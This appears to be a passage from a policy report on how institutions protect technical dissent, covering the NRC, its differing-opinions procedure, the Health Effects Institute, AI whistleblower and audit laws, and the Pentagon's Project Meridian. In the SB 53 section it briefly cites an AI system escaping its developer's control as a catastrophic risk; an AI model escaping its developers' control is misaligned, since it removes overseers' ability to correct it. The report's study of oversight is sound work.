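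Analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could write what they thought for more than 20 years. Its rules protected them from the Pentagon and from either party alone, but did not protect the office from a majority in Congress that wanted to save money. The President's Science Advisory Committee was also candid and also depended on one patron. The Government Accountability Office now does some of OTA's former work.

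### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The reactor cooling hearings and the treatment of critics such as Gofman and Tamplin had convinced many people that the AEC could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. In October 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and split its work between two agencies. A new energy research agency, later absorbed by the Department of Energy, took over weapons and reactor development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took over safety.

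The separation should have made safety warnings less awkward, since the regulator's managers no longer had a reactor program to defend. A decision in March 1979 suggests that it did. The NRC ordered five reactors in the eastern United States to shut down because engineers had found an error in a computer program used to calculate how well the reactors' pipes would withstand an earthquake. The shutdowns cost utilities a great deal of money, although the hazard had not harmed anyone.

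The limits of the reform also became clear that same month. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, had turned off the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so it wasn't damaged. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent more than a year trying to interest his superiors in the incident. He got a meeting with two of the five commissioners on March 22, 1979. Six days later a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made much the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

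A presidential commission on the accident concluded that the NRC had sometimes "erred on the side of the industry's convenience." Most of the NRC's original staff had come from the AEC and brought its habits with them. Creswell had access to the facts and, as far as we know, was not punished, but he was hampered because nobody above him had to respond.

The NRC's independence has weakened since. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. A commissioner considering whether to delay a reactor now has more reason to think about what the White House wants, although neither step gave the NRC the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power.

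### Differing professional opinions

The NRC also tried to protect people like Creswell directly. In 1980 it adopted a formal procedure for what it calls differing professional opinions. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision and cannot settle the matter informally can submit a written objection. The agency then appoints a panel, usually of three people, and the employee can suggest candidates for one seat. The panel interviews the employee and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to a higher official and can ask the NRC to publish the file.

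The procedure lets an employee choose the question, which JASON's members usually cannot do, and the employee already has the facts. It also requires managers to answer, a guarantee Creswell did not have. But those managers usually belong to the organization whose decision is in dispute.

Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), began warning in 1991 that cracked tubes in a reactor's steam generators could leak far more in an accident than the agency assumed. The tubes separate radioactive water from the steam that drives the turbines. After a tube failed at the Indian Point plant in New York in 2000, the NRC's committee of outside safety advisers examined his case. It reported in 2001 that several of his concerns had merit and needed more research, but it did not recommend scrapping the rules he had criticized. Hopenfeld kept his job, but the agency took about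 a decade to give him a serious answer.

Michael Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, got a quicker reply. In 2013 he argued that newly studied earthquake faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its license allowed for, and that it should close until its owner proved it could withstand the shaking. A panel disagreed with him, and the NRC denied his appeal in September 2014. The NRC then published the file, so outside seismologists could judge both arguments, though the Associated Press had already reported the dispute.

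Reviews of the procedure have been mixed. After a panel studied it in 1987, the NRC added a less formal first step because many employees had found the formal process intimidating. A 2018 internal study of reprisal at the agency found that some people who had filed objections believed that doing so had hurt their evaluations or lost them assignments. These perceptions may be mistaken, since someone who has lost an argument may see an ordinary setback as punishment, but employees deciding whether to speak up have little other evidence to rely on.

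In 2016 seven NRC electrical engineers petitioned the agency as private citizens, under a rule open to any member of the public. They were worried about a fault in the outside power supply that could disable a reactor's safety equipment. They may simply have wanted a faster or more visible answer, but it is still notable that they chose this route over the procedure the agency had made for its own staff.

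### The Health Effects Institute

The NRC's procedure protects employees after they disagree, whereas the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston tries to prevent sponsors from influencing the findings. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry founded it in 1980 because neither trusted the other's research on exhaust fumes, and each pays half of its core budget. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired.

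Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) can comment on its research plan, but they do not choose the studies or the scientists. One committee of outside experts selects and oversees the research. A second committee, which had no part in the selection, reviews each finished study and writes a commentary. HEI publishes the study and the commentary together, whatever the result.

HEI's hardest test came over fine particles, the soot and droplets small enough to reach deep into the lungs. In 1993 a Harvard team reported that the death rate in the dirtiest of six American cities was 26% higher than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. A larger study using American Cancer Society data found a 17% gap between the most and least polluted cities. The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members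 of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

Both sides accepted HEI as a referee. It chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which was given access to the confidential records. The team checked a sample of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates, repeated the calculations, and tested other explanations, such as differences in income, climate and access to doctors. In 2000 it reported gaps of 28% and 18%, almost the same as the original results. This confirmed the case for regulating exhaust, even though carmakers had provided half of HEI's funding. The team also found that sulfur dioxide was associated with deaths and that the risk was greater for people with less education.

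HEI has also published results that were awkward for the EPA. In 2002, HEI-funded researchers at Johns Hopkins University discovered that a default setting in their statistical software had exaggerated the short-term effect of particles. Correcting it lowered their estimate of the increase in deaths for each additional 10 micrograms per cubic meter from 0.41% to 0.27%. HEI arranged for other teams that had used the same method to redo their work and published the results together in 2003.

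HEI does not recommend policies, and its five-year plans partly reflect its sponsors' priorities. A danger that interested neither carmakers nor the EPA could go unstudied for a long time.

### Which features did the work?

The ratings in this table are rough judgments based on the cases above and on JASON's record.

| Design | Choice of question | Access to facts | Freedom to publish | Safety afterwards |
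|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON | Weak: clients usually ask | Strong, including secrets | Weak: clients own reports | Strong for members; clients twice tried to end the contract |
| APS beam weapons study | Strong: the society chose | Strong, with Pentagon consent | Strong after security review | Strong |
| OTA | Medium: Congress asked | Strong | Strong, apart from secret chapters | Strong for staff until Congress closed it |
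| NRC after the 1974 split | Medium: broad safety mandate | Strong: it can inspect plants | Medium: commissioners decide | Medium: the president can dismiss commissioners |
| Differing professional opinions | Strong: the employee chooses | Strong | Medium: the employee can ask for release | Medium: retaliation is against the rules, but some report it |
| HEI | Medium: sponsors comment | Strong in the particle study | Strong: it publishes every result | Strong |

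Access to facts is strong in every row, so it cannot explain why some warnings reached the public and others did not. Control over publication mattered more. Before anyone knew the results, APS and HEI had both committed to publishing them. A sponsor that agrees to such a rule in advance can only break it openly, whereas JASON's clients can withhold a report by doing nothing.

The second feature is that the organization under criticism could not cut off funding over one finding. The Pentagon did not pay for the beam weapons study or for OTA. Carmakers could have left HEI after the particle study, but they would have given up their half of the influence and appeared to be leaving because of the result. The NRC has stronger protection. The law requires the companies it regulates to pay fees, which have provided most of its budget since 1990. Although this looks like a conflict of interest,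 a utility that dislikes a ruling cannot stop paying or hire another regulator.

OTA's closure and JASON's two rescues suggest that dissent is safer with several sponsors than with one, but it matters more that the sponsors want different things. HEI works because carmakers would like exhaust to look harmless, while the EPA needs evidence that will hold up in court. If an AI institute were funded by the Pentagon and its contractors, both sponsors might be equally unhappy about a warning to slow down.

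Six cases are too few to separate the effects of these features cleanly. APS and HEI also had eminent leaders, and other experts could check their calculations. Most of these bodies also confined themselves to facts, which helped. JASON and HEI stay out of policy, and the APS group asked whether beam weapons could work, not whether the country should want them. Carter's paper came closer to giving advice, and the general asked OTA to withdraw it.

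HEI is probably the best model for use risk, because exhaust harms people even when the engine runs as its owner wants. Its experience suggests that researchers can safely measure this kind of harm with a sponsor's money if the rules are right. None of the designs does much to protect someone who wants to say that a working system should not exist.

### Whistleblowers and auditors in 2026

Several new arrangements could protect people who raise warnings at AI companies, though most have only just begun. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of companies that train the most powerful models. It works somewhat like the NRC's procedure, but it also lets employees report outside the organization, to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Within the company, they can report to someone with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide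 an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

The law deals with the problem that made the cuts to Tamplin's staff hard to judge. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway, so managers who say that money was short would need to back this up.

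But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly covers reports of illegal conduct. The danger reported must also be a catastrophic risk, unless the company has broken the law that provides the protection. The legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

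SB 53 therefore gives the most protection to employees who report loss-of-control risk and the least to those who report use risk. It would give little help to an employee who thought the Pentagon was lawfully using a model for mass surveillance, the case that worried Anthropic. The law protects reports to officials and managers but not to the press, and it does not cover university researchers. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information each year about employees' reports, which may give the first indication of whether anyone uses the law.

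Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of its kind. An auditor can look at things an employee might be afraid to mention, and because the law requires the audits, a company cannot cancel them after a bad year. How independent the audits are will depend largely on who selects the auditor, who pays, and how much of the result the public sees.

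The White House accord on AI has weaker rules. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. Each company will therefore have considerable influence over what its first auditor examines.

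The companies will also hire the auditors who judge them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), shows why this matters. Factories there had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.

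Under the old arrangement, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. Auditors under the new one were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. The experiment is unusually direct evidence that auditors report more honestly when the client cannot choose them. But it changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the payments alone, and smokestacks are easier to measure than AI models.

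The companies could copy this without waiting for a law. Each could pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue, and an outside board could assign the auditors and publish their findings. The carmakers that fund HEI have accepted a similar arrangement for more than 40 years. But they had a regulator as a partner and expected regulation whether or not they took part.

### Project Meridian

The Pentagon's newest advisory project has few of these protections. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian to identify the weapons and technologies the military will need in future wars. Its leaders are Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX; Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, who was speaker of the House when Congress closed OTA. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, oversees it.

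The group has until January 28, 2027, to deliver its findings in a public report with a classified annex, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk, Luckey and Gingrich get 120 days to map America's future wars*. Hegseth's memo lists AI, autonomy and directed energy (the subject of the 1987 beam weapons study) among the fields that will change warfare. He told troops that the project "is not about developing new strategies or new policies," and he asked the group for ways to start building and fielding the technologies. This leaves the group little room to find that the military should do without one of them.

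In November the watchdog groups CREW, Public Citizen and POGO sued to stop the project. Their *Complaint* (2026) argues that the project is a federal advisory committee, which by law needs a charter, open meetings and records, and a fair balance of members. The groups say it has held at least two closed meetings and has no members who would weigh the public risks of relying on AI in military action.

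The groups object mainly to the members' financial interests. *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that, by the groups' count, 19 of the 21 members work in the private sector, including the executive vice chair of Oracle's board and the chief executive of Axon. SpaceX has received more than $8 billion in defense contracts in 2026, and Anduril has secured about $25 billion. The groups argue that such members gain if the Pentagon buys more advanced weapons and also need "to stay in the DoD's good graces."

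The plaintiffs say the members without such interests do not provide balance either. *Pentagon Pete’s New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing* (Forster, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs singled out Gingrich as a close ally of the president. The Project On Government Oversight, one of the three groups, asked for a seat on the panel and got no reply.

*Project Meridian lawsuit* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that, before the suit, a Pentagon spokesperson told NPR that MITRE, rather than the famous participants, is responsible for the analysis and recommendations. The spokesperson also said that MITRE, which manages JASON as well, applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. The report adds that the Pentagon did not say whether Musk and Luckey are working as contractors or as temporary government employees, who come under federal ethics laws. The Dispute Index found no public response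 to the lawsuit as of November 3, and the Pentagon did not immediately respond when Forster asked for comment later that month.

MITRE's involvement in Meridian is a safeguard if MITRE's analysts can overrule Meridian's leaders. But JASON is independent mainly because it chooses its own members, and Hegseth announced Meridian's leaders himself. An Anduril executive who told the Pentagon that autonomous weapons weren't ready would be advising Anduril's most important customer against Anduril's own interest, seven months after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for saying something similar about Claude.

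A reasonable case for including such people is that companies now build much of the technology the Pentagon wants, and their engineers know its faults better than most professors do. The beam weapons study benefited from members who worked at military laboratories. But a professional society chose that study's members, private foundations paid for it, and other physicists reviewed the report before its release. In *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* (Turse 2026), former defense officials and contracting experts predict waste and abuse from Meridian and a planned command for autonomous warfare.

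The critics have interests too, since all three groups campaign on government ethics or military spending. A court has not yet decided whether the advisory committee law applies. On November 16, the groups asked the judge to halt the project and make the Pentagon preserve its records, according to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026). If the Pentagon keeps those records and eventually has to release them, outsiders could compare the drafts with the final report and see whether it left out any member's objections.
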